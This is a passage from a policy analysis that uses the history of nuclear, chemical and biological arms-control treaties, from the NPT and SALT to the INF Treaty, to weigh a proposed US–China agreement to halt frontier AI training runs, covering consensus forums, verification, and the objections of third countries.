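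The other reply is that Article VI made the inequality temporary. According to Burr, the United States and Russia have cut their arsenals by about 85% from Cold War levels. But they did so mostly after 1990, under separate agreements, and have since been modernising what remains. In May 2026, the Mexican delegation (2026) regretted that the treaty's review conference had ended without agreement for the third time in a row. India tested what it called a peaceful device in 1974, and weapons in 1998. Because of the 1967 cut-off date, it could now join the treaty only by giving up its nuclear weapons.

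### How far the comparison with AI holds

The NPT let the United States and the Soviet Union keep their nuclear weapons and build more, and the Soviet stockpile grew until the mid-1980s. A superintelligence treaty would bind the United States and China first, since the MIRI draft would require them to stop training runs that almost no other country can carry out. India's objection would be weaker against such a treaty but would still partly apply, because the two countries would keep the best existing models and hold the only seats on the council. The MIRI draft is also harsher on other states than the NPT in how it handles amendments, which under the NPT bind only the parties that ratify them.

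A treaty that binds the countries writing it is also much harder for them to agree on. The NPT did not require either superpower to let the other inspect its weapons, and the inspections they argued about for a year were to take place in third countries. The United States made a real concession in giving up the MLF, but the Senate had already turned against the fleet. Washington and Beijing would have to accept limits on a technology that both regard as vital, and check each other's compliance.

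The United States and China also lack the shared interest that kept the co-chairmen working together. Moscow first wanted the NPT to keep the bomb from West Germany, and American officials thought that China's tests and the Arab–Israeli war of 1967 then made it worry about proliferation elsewhere too. Each superpower had more to fear from new nuclear states than from the other when it came to proliferation, whereas the United States and China mostly fear each other's AI. That could change if both governments came to see superintelligence itself as the danger, as MIRI hopes they will. Otherwise, the closer equivalent of the NPT would be a pact that let both countries keep developing AI while denying it to everyone else. They might find that easier to sign, but India could object to it on the same grounds as it objected to the NPT.

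Unlike MIRI's agreement, the NPT could survive holdouts, and it could also wait longer for countries to join. The treaty entered into force four and a half years after the first American draft, and West Germany ratified it five years after that. On this schedule, the couple of years that MIRI gives a joint American and Chinese pause would end before the most capable third country joined the treaty.

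## Consensus forums and the two-power drafts brought to them

The Geneva committee to which the United States and the Soviet Union brought the NPT is now the larger Conference on Disarmament. It has not produced a treaty since 1996, because any of its 65 members can block a negotiation. This record is one of the best arguments for having two countries agree on AI limits first. But the two superpowers also brought other joint drafts to Geneva, and the outcomes of those drafts support the argument less strongly.

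### How one country can stop the Conference

The rules of the Conference on Disarmament (2022) require consensus for every decision, and in practice a single member's objection defeats a proposal. Each January the members must adopt an agenda for the year and then a programme of work. They must also renew the previous year's working groups, so a government that accepted a negotiation one year can refuse it the next. Changing the rules also requires a decision of the Conference, so any member can block an attempt to end the consensus requirement.

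The consensus rule applies to much more than treaty texts. In 2025, 32 non-member countries asked to take part in the Conference on Disarmament's meetings, and the members could agree on only 16 of them (Conference on Disarmament, 2025). Since 1982, 28 countries, including some of those 32, have applied for full membership and are still waiting. In 2025 the members held 29 formal plenary meetings and set up five subsidiary bodies, several of which discussed "areas of possible convergence related to the possible future work" of the same bodies. In March 2022 the members acknowledged a "longstanding impasse" in a decision that appears in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Documents of the Conference on Disarmament* (2026).

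### India and the test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty (CTBT) would prohibit all nuclear explosions, including those underground. The Conference negotiated it from January 1994 to August 1996. India had first called for a halt to testing in 1954 and had co-sponsored the UN resolution in favour of the talks, but in 1996 it turned against the text. It objected that the nuclear powers would not commit to a timetable for disarmament and could keep improving their weapons with computer simulations. It also objected to the entry-into-force clause, which required 44 named countries with nuclear reactors, including India, to ratify the treaty before it could take effect. Britain, China and Russia had insisted on this clause because they did not want to give up testing while India and Pakistan remained free to test.

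In early August, the United States and China settled one of their last disputes, over China's wish to make inspections hard to launch. They agreed that at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council would have to approve an inspection. The other negotiators accepted the change, but India still refused to let the Conference adopt the text or even forward it to New York.

Australia then took the text directly to the UN General Assembly, which decides by vote. The Assembly adopted the treaty on 10 September 1996, about three weeks after India's refusal. The vote was 158 to 3, with India, Bhutan and Libya against and five abstentions.

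But the Assembly adopted the clause on entry into force along with the rest, so India could still keep the treaty from taking legal effect, even though it could no longer block the text. Thirty years later the CTBT is still not in force. Nine of the 44 required ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023. The treaty has still had some effect. A worldwide network of monitoring stations already operates, and from mid-1998 to the end of 2025 North Korea was the only country to announce a nuclear test. But the inspections that the Americans and Chinese had bargained over cannot begin until the treaty enters into force.

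### Pakistan and fissile material

A fissile material cut-off treaty would ban the production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium for weapons. The General Assembly called for one in 1993 and the Conference agreed on a mandate in 1995, but apart from a few weeks in 1998 the members have never negotiated it. In May 2009 every member, including Pakistan, adopted a programme of work that provided for talks. Pakistan then objected to the schedule and other practical arrangements, and the programme lapsed at the end of the session. In January 2010 Pakistan delayed even the adoption of the agenda for several days, then refused to accept a new programme.

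Pakistan objected because a ban on new production would leave existing stocks alone, and it believed that India had more material. In 2008, nuclear exporters had also exempted India from their ban on trade with countries outside the NPT, which let India import fuel for its power reactors and save its own uranium for weapons. At a session in 2013, Pakistan claimed not to understand why the deadlock troubled other members so much, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CD discusses revitalisation efforts*.

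Other countries could have moved these talks to the General Assembly, as they did with the test ban. They have only set up expert groups, most recently in 2016, when Pakistan cast the only vote against. This is partly because there is no finished text to adopt, and partly because a treaty without Pakistan would leave out one of the few countries still producing the material. China has also wanted to keep the subject in the Conference. It has never announced a halt to its own production, and Pakistan's refusal has let China avoid taking a position on the details.

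### What the two blockages prove

Supporters of a bilateral-first AI treaty can argue that in a universal forum some country will always object, most likely one that hopes to catch up with the leaders. The United States and China would only have to persuade each other. *Does the Conference on Disarmament have a future?* blames the conference's paralysis on an "extreme version of the consensus rule" and on members who put national preferences above the common good, and it recommends moving the main subjects elsewhere.

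Pakistan's Tahir Hussain Andrabi, who became president of the Conference in August 2026, rejects this diagnosis. He said that the same body negotiated the landmark treaties under essentially the same rules, and that a bus is not at fault when its passengers cannot agree on a destination (APP's *International security environment deteriorated markedly* (2026)). Pakistan is hardly neutral here, but the Conference did agree by consensus on a complete ban on chemical weapons in 1992.

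Andrabi's history doesn't mention that the committee's presidency began to rotate among all members in January 1979. Until 1978, the American and Soviet delegates had run the committee as permanent co-chairmen, and they could send a joint draft to the General Assembly even when some members disliked it. So the superpowers could advance their drafts more easily before 1979 than afterward.

### Ten days in Moscow, 1963

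The Partial Test Ban Treaty is the fastest case. American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow on 15 July 1963 and initialled the text on 25 July. They opened it to every country on 8 August without wider negotiation. It entered into force on 10 October, by which time about a hundred governments had signed.

The ten days followed almost five years of failed talks on a complete ban. The main obstacle had been inspection of underground tests. The Soviet Union had offered two or three visits a year, and the United States wanted seven. The three powers reached a treaty by leaving out underground tests, which they continued for decades. The treaty banned explosions in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space, which each power could detect from outside the others' territory. France and China refused to sign, and China tested its first bomb in the atmosphere a year later.

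The founders also kept control over changes. An amendment needs a majority of the parties, including all three founders, and then binds everyone. In January 1991, a group of non-nuclear parties used this procedure to propose turning the treaty into a complete ban. Most parties were sympathetic, but the United States made clear that it would veto the change, and the conference ended without an amendment. The MIRI draft would give its two founders more control, since they could also change the terms without majority approval.

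### Three joint drafts that became treaties

The two superpowers used the method of the NPT three more times between 1969 and 1975.

In March 1969 the Soviet Union proposed to ban all military uses of the seabed, while the United States, which had listening devices on the ocean floor to track submarines, wanted to ban only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. Their joint draft of October 1969 followed the American version. Coastal states worried about their rights over the continental shelf, and Canada pointed out that few countries had the means to check what lay on the ocean floor. After three rounds of revision, the text protected coastal states' legal claims and allowed a party to ask others, or the United Nations, for help with verification. The UN General Assembly approved it in December 1970 by 104 votes to 2, and the treaty opened for signature in February 1971.

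The ban on biological weapons started with a British draft of 1969. The Soviet Union at first insisted on dealing with chemical and biological weapons together, but dropped this demand in March 1971. That August the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical texts, and the convention was open for signature by April 1972. Their texts left out Britain's proposal for the UN Secretary-General to investigate suspected attacks. Instead, a party with a complaint would have to take it to the Security Council, where both powers had a veto. Other countries obtained a firmer promise of talks on chemical weapons, but no inspections. The Soviet Union then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, and Boris Yeltsin admitted the violation only in 1992.

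The two powers presented their third draft, on environmental warfare, in August 1975. It would ban governments from using floods, earthquakes or changes in the weather as weapons, but only where the effects were "widespread, long-lasting or severe". Mexico objected that this implied permission for anything milder. The two powers kept the threshold but agreed to a committee of experts to look into complaints. In December 1976 the Assembly voted 96 to 8 in favour, with 30 abstentions. This was much weaker support than the other two drafts received, and Mexico never joined the treaty.

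### The radiological draft of 1979

The superpowers' next joint text, a July 1979 proposal to ban radiological weapons, never became a treaty. Such weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion, and nobody was known to have any. The non-aligned countries feared that a definition excluding nuclear weapons would make those weapons look legitimate. Sweden argued that an attack on a nuclear power station was a far likelier way to spread radiation and wanted the treaty to forbid it, a demand that gained support after Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981. The United States did not want to mix the two subjects. The talks lasted more than a decade, and the Conference on Disarmament still had radiological weapons on its agenda for 2026.

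The new procedure was probably part of the reason, because the two powers no longer controlled the chair. But they had also stopped pushing for the draft. The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan five months after they presented it, and neither government was likely to spend much effort overcoming Swedish objections to a ban on weapons that did not exist.

### Chemical weapons, where the wider treaty came first

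In June 1990 George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed an agreement to stop producing chemical weapons and to cut their stocks to 5,000 tons each by the end of 2002, with inspections. The United States and the Soviet Union had by far the largest stocks in the world, so this was close to the ideal bilateral first step. But the agreement never entered into force. The two sides did not finish the detailed inspection procedures, Russia struggled to pay for destroying its weapons, and in 1996 the Russian government told the United States that the agreement had outlived its usefulness.

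The Conference had been working on a worldwide ban since 1980. Under the bilateral plan, each power would have kept a small reserve of chemical weapons until every country capable of making them had joined the worldwide treaty. Many other countries saw this as another NPT, which let a few states keep weapons that the rest had to forgo, and in May 1991 Bush gave up the planned US reserve. The Conference reached consensus on the text in September 1992, and the Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force in 1997. Russia finished destroying its declared stocks in 2017 and the United States in 2023.

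The two powers still contributed a good deal without a treaty of their own. Under a 1989 memorandum, they exchanged figures on their stocks and held trial inspections of each other, so both had some experience with verification when the wider negotiation turned to it. Scott Bessent expects the United States and China to exchange testing methods, which could be useful in the same way whether or not it leads to a bilateral agreement.

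| Text | Who agreed first | What happened in the wider forum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban, 1963 | The United States, Soviet Union and Britain | No wider negotiation | In force in eleven weeks; about 125 parties, without France and China |
| Seabed treaty | The two superpowers, 1969 | Three rounds of revision | In force since 1972; about 95 parties |
| Biological Weapons Convention | The two superpowers, 1971 | Minor changes within two months | In force since 1975; nearly 190 parties |
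| Environmental warfare | The two superpowers, 1975 | A year of talks; the threshold stayed | In force since 1978; about 80 parties |
| Radiological weapons | The two superpowers, 1979 | No consensus | Never adopted |
| Bilateral chemical weapons agreement | The two superpowers, 1990 | The worldwide convention overtook it | Never in force |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | About 40 countries together | Consensus in 1992 | In force since 1997; 193 parties |
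| Comprehensive test ban | The Conference, except India | India's veto, then a vote in the Assembly | Not in force; 178 ratifications |
| Fissile material ban | Nobody | Pakistan's veto | No text |

The joint drafts reached signature faster than the texts that many countries wrote together. From the first joint version to signature, the biological convention took eight months, the seabed treaty sixteen and the treaty on environmental warfare twenty-one, compared with twelve years for the chemical convention. This supports the premise that two parties settle terms faster than many, but the comparison overstates the advantage. Neither superpower needed nuclear weapons on the seabed or earthquakes as weapons, and the United States had already unilaterally renounced biological weapons in 1969. None of the joint drafts required either country to admit inspectors.

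The Chemical Weapons Convention required much more of both powers, which had to destroy weapons they possessed and let international inspectors watch. A treaty to halt the training of frontier models would require similar sacrifices, so it resembles this convention more than any of the quick successes. The analogy has limits, since chemical weapons mattered less to either power by 1990 than AI does now, and chemical plants are spread over far more countries than advanced AI chips are. But the convention is still the closer precedent for the kind of agreement MIRI has in mind, and in that case the bilateral text failed.

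### Autonomous weapons, November 2026

The most recent test of a consensus forum concerned AI. For more than a decade, governments have met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to discuss weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. The convention's 128 parties also decide by consensus. In September 2026 an expert group agreed on a text defining such weapons, a step toward possible treaty talks (The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026)). A review conference in Geneva was due to decide in November whether to start those talks.

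Russia stalled the autonomous weapons talks on their opening day, 16 November, in a dispute over the rights of observers, according to Arete News' *Russia stalls talks as countries push for autonomous weapons treaty* (2026). Around 100 countries wanted legally binding rules. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed such rules, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*.

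*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the last night of the UN talks. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty. On Friday afternoon the delegates were considering a "framework protocol". By two in the morning the proposal was only to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia would not accept "negotiate", and by half past three the text provided only that states would "elaborate" an instrument, and no longer mentioned prohibitions or restrictions. States have until 2028 to do this, and it is still undecided whether the result will bind anyone. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, nevertheless called the outcome a "significant achievement", according to *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026).

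Universal membership does not fully explain the failure in Geneva, because the countries that used the veto were major military powers. Even negotiating alone, the United States and Russia would not have produced binding rules. Washington's behaviour that week also suggests that a bilateral understanding might not spread far. On 20 November, hours before the conference ended, Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI, while the American delegation in Geneva was resisting an attempt to write a similar commitment into law.

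A similar gap had appeared a year earlier, in autumn 2025. Despite the Lima statement on nuclear weapons, the United States under its new president opposed a General Assembly resolution on the risks of using AI in nuclear command systems, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The United Nations reported that the draft still passed in committee, 118 to 9.

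### The UN dialogue of July 2026

The closest thing to a universal forum on AI in general is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the UN General Assembly created in 2025. It first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, and all 193 member states were invited, along with companies, scientists and campaigners. Participants exchange views there but do not negotiate treaties, so no government has had occasion to block one. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the United States sent an adviser from the White House science office, who spoke about adoption and economic growth. A second session will be held in New York in May 2027, and the Assembly has not yet provided for a third.

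Of the groups that sent in comments during the preparations, only governments put help with building AI capacity first, while most of the others put safety first. Even with no vetoes, a treaty written now by majority vote of the 193 governments would probably deal with access to AI before limits on it. China has responded to governments' demand for help with capacity by creating its own World AI Cooperation Organization. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries had signed its founding agreement by August.

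### Votes, willing groups and the value of consensus

Countries can get around a veto in a consensus forum more easily than the Conference's record suggests. In March 2013 Iran, North Korea and Syria blocked the Arms Trade Treaty, which regulates exports of conventional weapons, at a conference that required consensus. Five days later the General Assembly adopted it by a large majority. Countries that want a treaty can also leave the forum. When talks under the conventional weapons convention produced only partial limits on landmines in 1996, Canada invited willing governments to negotiate a complete ban, and they had one ready to sign fourteen months later. There are enough votes for a similar move on autonomous weapons, since the UN General Assembly resolution *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) passed by 164 votes to 6.

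The weakness of both methods is that major powers can stay out. The United States, Russia and China never joined the landmine ban, and the United States and Russia are outside the Arms Trade Treaty. The landmine ban still saves lives in the countries that accept it, but a limit on superintelligence would achieve little without the United States and China.

The blockages in Geneva are a good reason to keep an AI treaty out of a consensus forum, but they don't by themselves show that two countries should write it. The argument for starting with the United States and China is that no procedure can replace their consent. If another country then blocked their text in a consensus forum, the two governments could put it to a vote in the General Assembly, as Australia did with the test ban in 1996.

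However, governments that lose a vote on a treaty do not have to join it. The treaty on environmental warfare, which 38 governments declined to support in the Assembly, has about 80 parties. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took twelve years to agree by consensus, has 193. Chemical weapons mattered to more governments, but the long negotiation had also removed objections, such as the objection to the superpowers' reserve stocks, before anyone had to sign.

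## SALT, the arms agreement that stayed between two states

The joint drafts that the superpowers brought to Geneva mostly restricted weapons that neither much wanted. The Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in Helsinki in November 1969, dealt with the missiles they aimed at each other. The two countries signed three main agreements and never invited another country to join any of them.

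### The limits of 1972 and 1979

Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed the first two SALT agreements in Moscow on 26 May 1972. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which had no end date, restricted missile defences, because a good defence on one side would have pushed the other to build more missiles. The Interim Agreement froze offensive launchers for five years while talks continued. SALT II, which Brezhnev and Jimmy Carter signed in Vienna on 18 June 1979, would have replaced the freeze with equal ceilings.

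| Limit | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptors to shoot down missiles (1972) | 200, at two sites | 200, at two sites |
| Interceptors after a 1974 protocol | 100, at one site | 100, at one site |
| Silos for intercontinental missiles (1972) | 1,054 | 1,618 |
| Missile tubes on submarines (1972) | 710 | 950 |
| Modern missile submarines (1972) | 44 | 62 |
| All long-range launchers and heavy bombers (SALT II) | 2,400, falling to 2,250 | 2,400, falling to 2,250 |

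The Arms Control Association's *Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I)* lists the silo and submarine figures, which favoured the Soviet Union. The United States accepted them because the freeze did not cover bombers, where the US was ahead, or the number of warheads per missile, which the US was quickly increasing.

Each side used what the texts call national technical means, chiefly photographic satellites, to check the other's compliance, and promised not to interfere with the other side's satellites or other means of checking. Neither let inspectors in. A joint commission heard complaints but could not penalise either side, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation (2017). Satellites were enough to check the limits because they can count silos, and submarines in a shipyard, though not the warheads inside a missile. In the 1970s both countries added thousands of warheads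 without breaking the limits.

SALT II never entered into force. Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate the ABM Treaty, led the opposition. According to *The Nitze Scenario*, a chapter on that campaign, he thought the Soviet Union was gaining strength and using it to take risks. In January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate to put off its vote, and the Senate never took up the treaty again. Both governments largely kept to its limits anyway until 1986, when Ronald Reagan abandoned them.

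The SALT talks are poor evidence that two parties settle terms quickly. The first agreements took two and a half years, and SALT II took almost seven more.

### Other countries' weapons, and American weapons in other countries

The Soviet delegation wanted to count every nuclear weapon that could reach the other side's territory. This would have included American aircraft based in Europe, but not the Soviet missiles aimed at Western Europe, which could not reach the United States. In July 1970 Henry Kissinger, then Nixon's national security adviser, told the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the best solution was to count neither. Dobrynin saw no insurmountable difficulty in that, according to the *Memorandum of Conversation* published by the State Department's Office of the Historian in *Foreign Relations of the United States*.

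The Soviet Union raised the issue of the aircraft for years, but both SALT agreements on offensive weapons left them out. This compromise suited the two powers better than it suited West Germany, which faced missiles that no agreement limited. In London in October 1977, Chancellor Helmut Schmidt warned that strategic limits confined to the superpowers would weaken Western Europe's security unless the military imbalance there was also dealt with. The two powers did not negotiate over those missiles until the talks that led to the INF Treaty of 1987.

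British and French submarines were harder to set aside, since they could reach Soviet cities and the United States did not command them. On 17 May 1972 the Soviet delegation said it would accept up to 50 modern missile submarines, with 800 missile tubes, for the United States and its NATO allies together. The United States had 41 submarines with 656 tubes. That left nine submarines and 144 tubes, which matches the British and French fleets then in service or planned, at sixteen tubes per submarine. The Soviet Union also claimed the right to match any additional allied submarines with the same number of its own. Gerard Smith, the chief American negotiator, replied a week later that the United States did not accept the argument.

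The agreement therefore did not cover British or French forces, and the two powers drew opposite conclusions from the omission. Zubenko (2025), in *Beyond the Bilateral*, traces the dispute from the first SALT talks to the present. Washington had good reason to refuse a joint total that included British and French forces. It would have been bargaining over forces whose owners had not agreed to any limit, and a French decision to build a submarine could have legally entitled Moscow to another one.

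Article IX of the ABM Treaty barred both powers from transferring missile defences to other states or deploying them abroad, and an agreed statement, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, extended the ban to blueprints. The allies lost little from this. Britain, France and China gained from the treaty without signing it, because their small missile forces would have had difficulty getting through a nationwide Soviet or American defence.

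A similar ban on transferring offensive weapons would have been much worse for Britain, which bought its submarine missiles from the United States. The American delegation said in April 1972 that Article IX set no precedent for offensive weapons. The Soviet Union pressed for a ban on transferring them in SALT II, and the table of contents in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *SALT TWO Joint Draft Text* (1975) lists separate articles on transfers and circumvention. The final treaty has only the circumvention article, in which each side promises not to get round the limits "through any other state or states".

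The allies worried that Moscow would use this clause to challenge American help with their weapons, especially cruise missiles. Soon after the signing, the United States assured them in a formal statement to NATO that existing cooperation would continue. In July 1980 the United States agreed to sell Britain Trident missiles, so the clause did not block the most important transfer. But the talks could make American officials cautious. *Letter from Gerard C. Smith to Henry A. Kissinger* (1970) had advised against helping the French weapons programme, partly because it might endanger SALT.

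### A note passed at a concert

Soviet and Chinese troops fought on their border in 1969. In April 1970, in Vienna, the chief Soviet negotiator, Vladimir Semenov, proposed measures to reduce the risk that a "provocative attack by a third party" would start a war, according to an editors' note to Smith's *Letter From the Chief of the Delegation to the Strategic Arms Limitation* (1970). His only concrete example was a limit on where missile submarines could patrol.

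He was bolder in early July, when he handed Smith a note at a concert. According to both Smith's and Kissinger's memoirs, it proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union act together to prevent any provocative attack that either discovered, or retaliate together if they were too late. The note did not name China, but it could hardly have referred to anyone else, since the other nuclear powers, Britain and France, were American allies. The Office of the Historian's *Index* to the SALT documents also lists "provocative attacks" under the People's Republic.

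China had come up in the missile-defence talks too. In June 1970 Kissinger wrote to Nixon that the Soviets took a limited agreement to mean one that allowed only the defences needed against third countries. Nixon wrote "very significant! China" beside the sentence, according to the Office of the Historian's *Round Two at Vienna, April 18–August 13, 1970*.

Washington declined the proposal in the note, though it avoided saying no at first. On 9 July Kissinger told Dobrynin that the text seemed "almost to suggest a form of alliance" against countries that committed provocative acts, and that a matter of such political weight belonged at a higher level than SALT. Dobrynin was already backing away from the clause. He said he had had doubts about it and it would not hold up an agreement. Later that month, according to the Office of the Historian's *Foreign Relations, 1969–1976, Volume XII*, Kissinger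 offered to separate accidents that concerned only the two countries, such as an unauthorised launch, from questions that affected others. The 1971 agreement on nuclear accidents covers the first group and provides for no joint action against anyone.

Kissinger also told Dobrynin that Smith had no authority to negotiate this, and that he and Dobrynin would have to do it themselves. He handled much of SALT this way. In January 1971 he offered Dobrynin the bargain that eventually broke the deadlock, a treaty on missile defences and a freeze on new offensive missiles. Senior American security officials did not know the channel existed, according to University of Virginia Press' *Nixon and Arms Control*. In his memoir *Doubletalk* (1980), quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Gerard C. Smith*, Smith complained of a "random process of high-level and somewhat erratic participation". Because even the chief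 negotiator did not always know the terms, allies had little hope of influencing them.

In July 1971, a year after the concert, Kissinger flew secretly to Beijing to arrange Nixon's visit. China probably would not have received him if the United States had agreed to Semenov's plan and China had found out.

### The 1973 agreement and the fear of joint rule

Brezhnev tried a different approach in 1972, proposing that the two powers renounce the use of nuclear weapons against each other. NATO relied on the threat of American nuclear weapons to deter a Soviet invasion, so this would have removed much of Western Europe's protection. It would also have left Moscow free to use nuclear weapons against China. Kissinger spent a year making the text harmless, with much help from Thomas Brimelow, a senior British diplomat.

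Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Agreement on the Prevention of Nuclear War in Washington on 22 June 1973. It committed the two countries to consult each other urgently if relations between them, or events elsewhere, threatened to lead to nuclear war. It left unchanged their obligations to allies and every country's right to defend itself.

Many Europeans nonetheless saw the agreement as the start of a condominium, or joint rule by the superpowers. Within days, *Telegram by Ambassador Pignatti to Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (1973) reported concern about what it meant for NATO's strategy and for an independent European defence. The French were the harshest critics. The scholar Phil Williams writes that they thought the superpowers were trying to confine any war to Europe and keep their own territory safe. At a NATO meeting that December, the French foreign minister, Michel Jobert, said the agreement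 had put the American nuclear commitment to Europe in question. Scowcroft passed Kissinger's account of the speech to Nixon in *Memorandum From the President’s Deputy Assistant for National Security Affairs (Scowcroft)*.

Williams calls these fears close to a caricature, given that a British official, Brimelow, had helped write the text. But Brimelow's role was secret, so it could reassure only those who knew of it. The Middle East war of October 1973 then provided evidence both for and against these fears. Brezhnev proposed sending American and Soviet troops to the region together. Nixon's government refused and put its forces on nuclear alert, so the two countries were clearly not ruling jointly. But the United States told its allies about the alert only after ordering it.

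China had more reason to be afraid. According to the Alicia Patterson Foundation's *The Real Question*, in May 1973 Kissinger reportedly told the British prime minister, Edward Heath, that Brezhnev had said Moscow could not much longer "remain indifferent" to the Chinese threat. Kissinger had kept Beijing informed about the Soviet drafts, but the agreement was still unwelcome there. In August Zhou Enlai told a Communist Party congress that the two superpowers "contend as well as collude with each other".

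This did little damage to SALT, which did not depend on cooperation from France or China. France kept building its own nuclear force, as it would have anyway, and China continued to deal with Washington because it feared Moscow more.

### Why SALT stayed closed, and the Lisbon exception

Britain, France and China together had about 1% of the world's nuclear warheads in 1972, by the usual estimates. The two superpowers could therefore limit their own arsenals without worrying that one of the three would overtake them. None of the three wanted to join, because a limit that was modest for a country with a thousand missiles could have left a force of sixty too small to be credible.

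SALT's form also made it hard to extend to other countries. The NPT has rules that any country can accept, but the SALT agreements set numerical limits for two particular countries. A third would have needed its own limit. Freezing Britain at its four submarines would have made its inferiority permanent, while offering it the American ceiling would have allowed it to build forty more.

START I, the superpowers' next treaty on long-range weapons, did come to include other countries. George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed it in July 1991, five months before the Soviet Union broke up and left weapons covered by the treaty in four states. Ukraine alone had about 1,900 long-range warheads on its territory, more than Britain, France and China combined, although Russia kept control of their launch. In the Lisbon Protocol of 23 May 1992, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine became parties to START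 I alongside Russia and the United States, and promised to join the NPT as states without nuclear weapons.

Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine joined a treaty that the United States and the Soviet Union had written, but they had leverage because they had inherited Soviet weapons and the treaty could not work without their participation. Ukraine's parliament attached conditions to its ratification in November 1993 and dropped them only after Ukraine had obtained reactor fuel, debt relief and a promise of security assurances. Russia would not bring the treaty, START I, into force until all three states had joined the NPT, which delayed it until 5 December 1994. Russia also signed the security assurances, but it seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of Ukraine in 2022.

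The same three states nearly joined the ABM Treaty. They signed an agreement on succession in 1997, but the US Senate never considered it. When George W. Bush withdrew from the treaty in 2001, he notified Russia and three other former Soviet republics, according to Atomic Archive's *Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972)*.

### What a US–China agreement on AI would share with SALT

A US–China limit on AI training would resemble SALT more than the NPT in that the two leading states would be restraining themselves. SALT shows that rivals can do this without trusting each other, provided each can count what the other has agreed to limit. Satellites can find a very large data centre, but they can't show what its chips are computing. An agreement that counted only buildings or chips would leave improvements in algorithms unlimited, much as SALT left warheads unlimited.

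The arguments over allied forces would probably return too. American companies own data centres in many countries, and China could demand that these count against the American limit, as the Soviet Union demanded for American aircraft in Europe. China might also ask for a higher limit of its own to make up for a French developer such as Mistral. Such a demand made sense in SALT, because a few more Soviet submarines could offset a few French ones. It would make sense for AI if the only danger were one side falling behind. But if any superintelligence would be a catastrophe, as MIRI believes, letting China train larger models because France does would only add to the risk.

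A third country's entry matters far more than it did in SALT. States other than the United States and China hold about 18% of the world's AI computing power, whereas states other than the United States and the Soviet Union held 1% of the warheads in 1972. They could also add computing power much faster than France could build submarines. The two powers would need these states to accept limits, so they could not dismiss resentment from third countries as Nixon and Brezhnev did. The MIRI draft's provision for "protective actions" against non-members is uncomfortably similar to Semenov's note. The draft would make the terms public and restrict them to a defined danger, but a government outside the agreement would still see that the two strongest powers had agreed on when to attack it.

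The form of an AI treaty, however, would make it easier to open to other countries than SALT was. A ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations can apply to every country in the same words, so the United States and China could include an accession clause from the start without setting a separate ceiling for each new member.

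## The end of the INF Treaty and the attempt to bring in China

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Unlike the limits in SALT, any country could have accepted this rule in the same words, but the treaty had no accession clause. The United States and Russia first called on all other countries to give up such missiles in 2007. By then several countries depended on them, and none agreed. The treaty ended in 2019. Donald Trump blamed Russia for cheating when he announced the American withdrawal, and pointed out that the treaty had never bound China.

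### What the treaty banned

In the mid-1970s the Soviet Union began deploying the SS-20, a mobile missile with three warheads that could reach Western Europe and most of Asia. NATO decided in December 1979 to station 572 American missiles in five European countries, while offering to negotiate limits on both sides' missiles. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* attributes the decision to a fear that Washington would not risk its own cities to defend European ones.

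In the INF talks, the United States wanted a strictly bilateral treaty that left out British and French forces, according to the U.S. State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)*. The Soviet Union asked in 1985 for as many SS-20 warheads as the United States, Britain and France had between them, but Mikhail Gorbachev dropped this demand the following year. At Reykjavik in October 1986, he and Ronald Reagan agreed that each side could keep 100 warheads outside Europe, where the Soviet ones would have threatened mainly China and Japan. In July 1987 Gorbachev gave up those Soviet warheads too, so China was rid of the SS-20s without having to limit its own missiles.

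West Germany had 72 older missiles that carried American warheads, and Moscow wanted the INF Treaty to cover them. Washington replied that a bilateral treaty could not deal with another country's missiles. Chancellor Helmut Kohl settled the dispute in August 1987 by declaring unilaterally that West Germany would dismantle its missiles if the two powers scrapped theirs. MIRI suggests that Taiwan could make a similar declaration about an AI agreement.

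By the end of May 1991 the two powers had destroyed 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet and 846 American. They could keep the warheads and guidance systems, and the treaty did not restrict missiles on ships or aircraft.

SALT had relied on satellites, but under the INF Treaty American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's countries. They checked the declared stocks, watched the missiles being destroyed, and made short-notice visits to listed sites, up to twenty a year at first. Each side also kept a permanent team at the gates of one missile factory in the other country. Soviet inspectors also had to visit American bases in Western Europe, so the host governments consented in separate agreements. A US–China treaty would need similar consent for inspections of American companies' data centres in other countries.

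### Missiles outside the treaty

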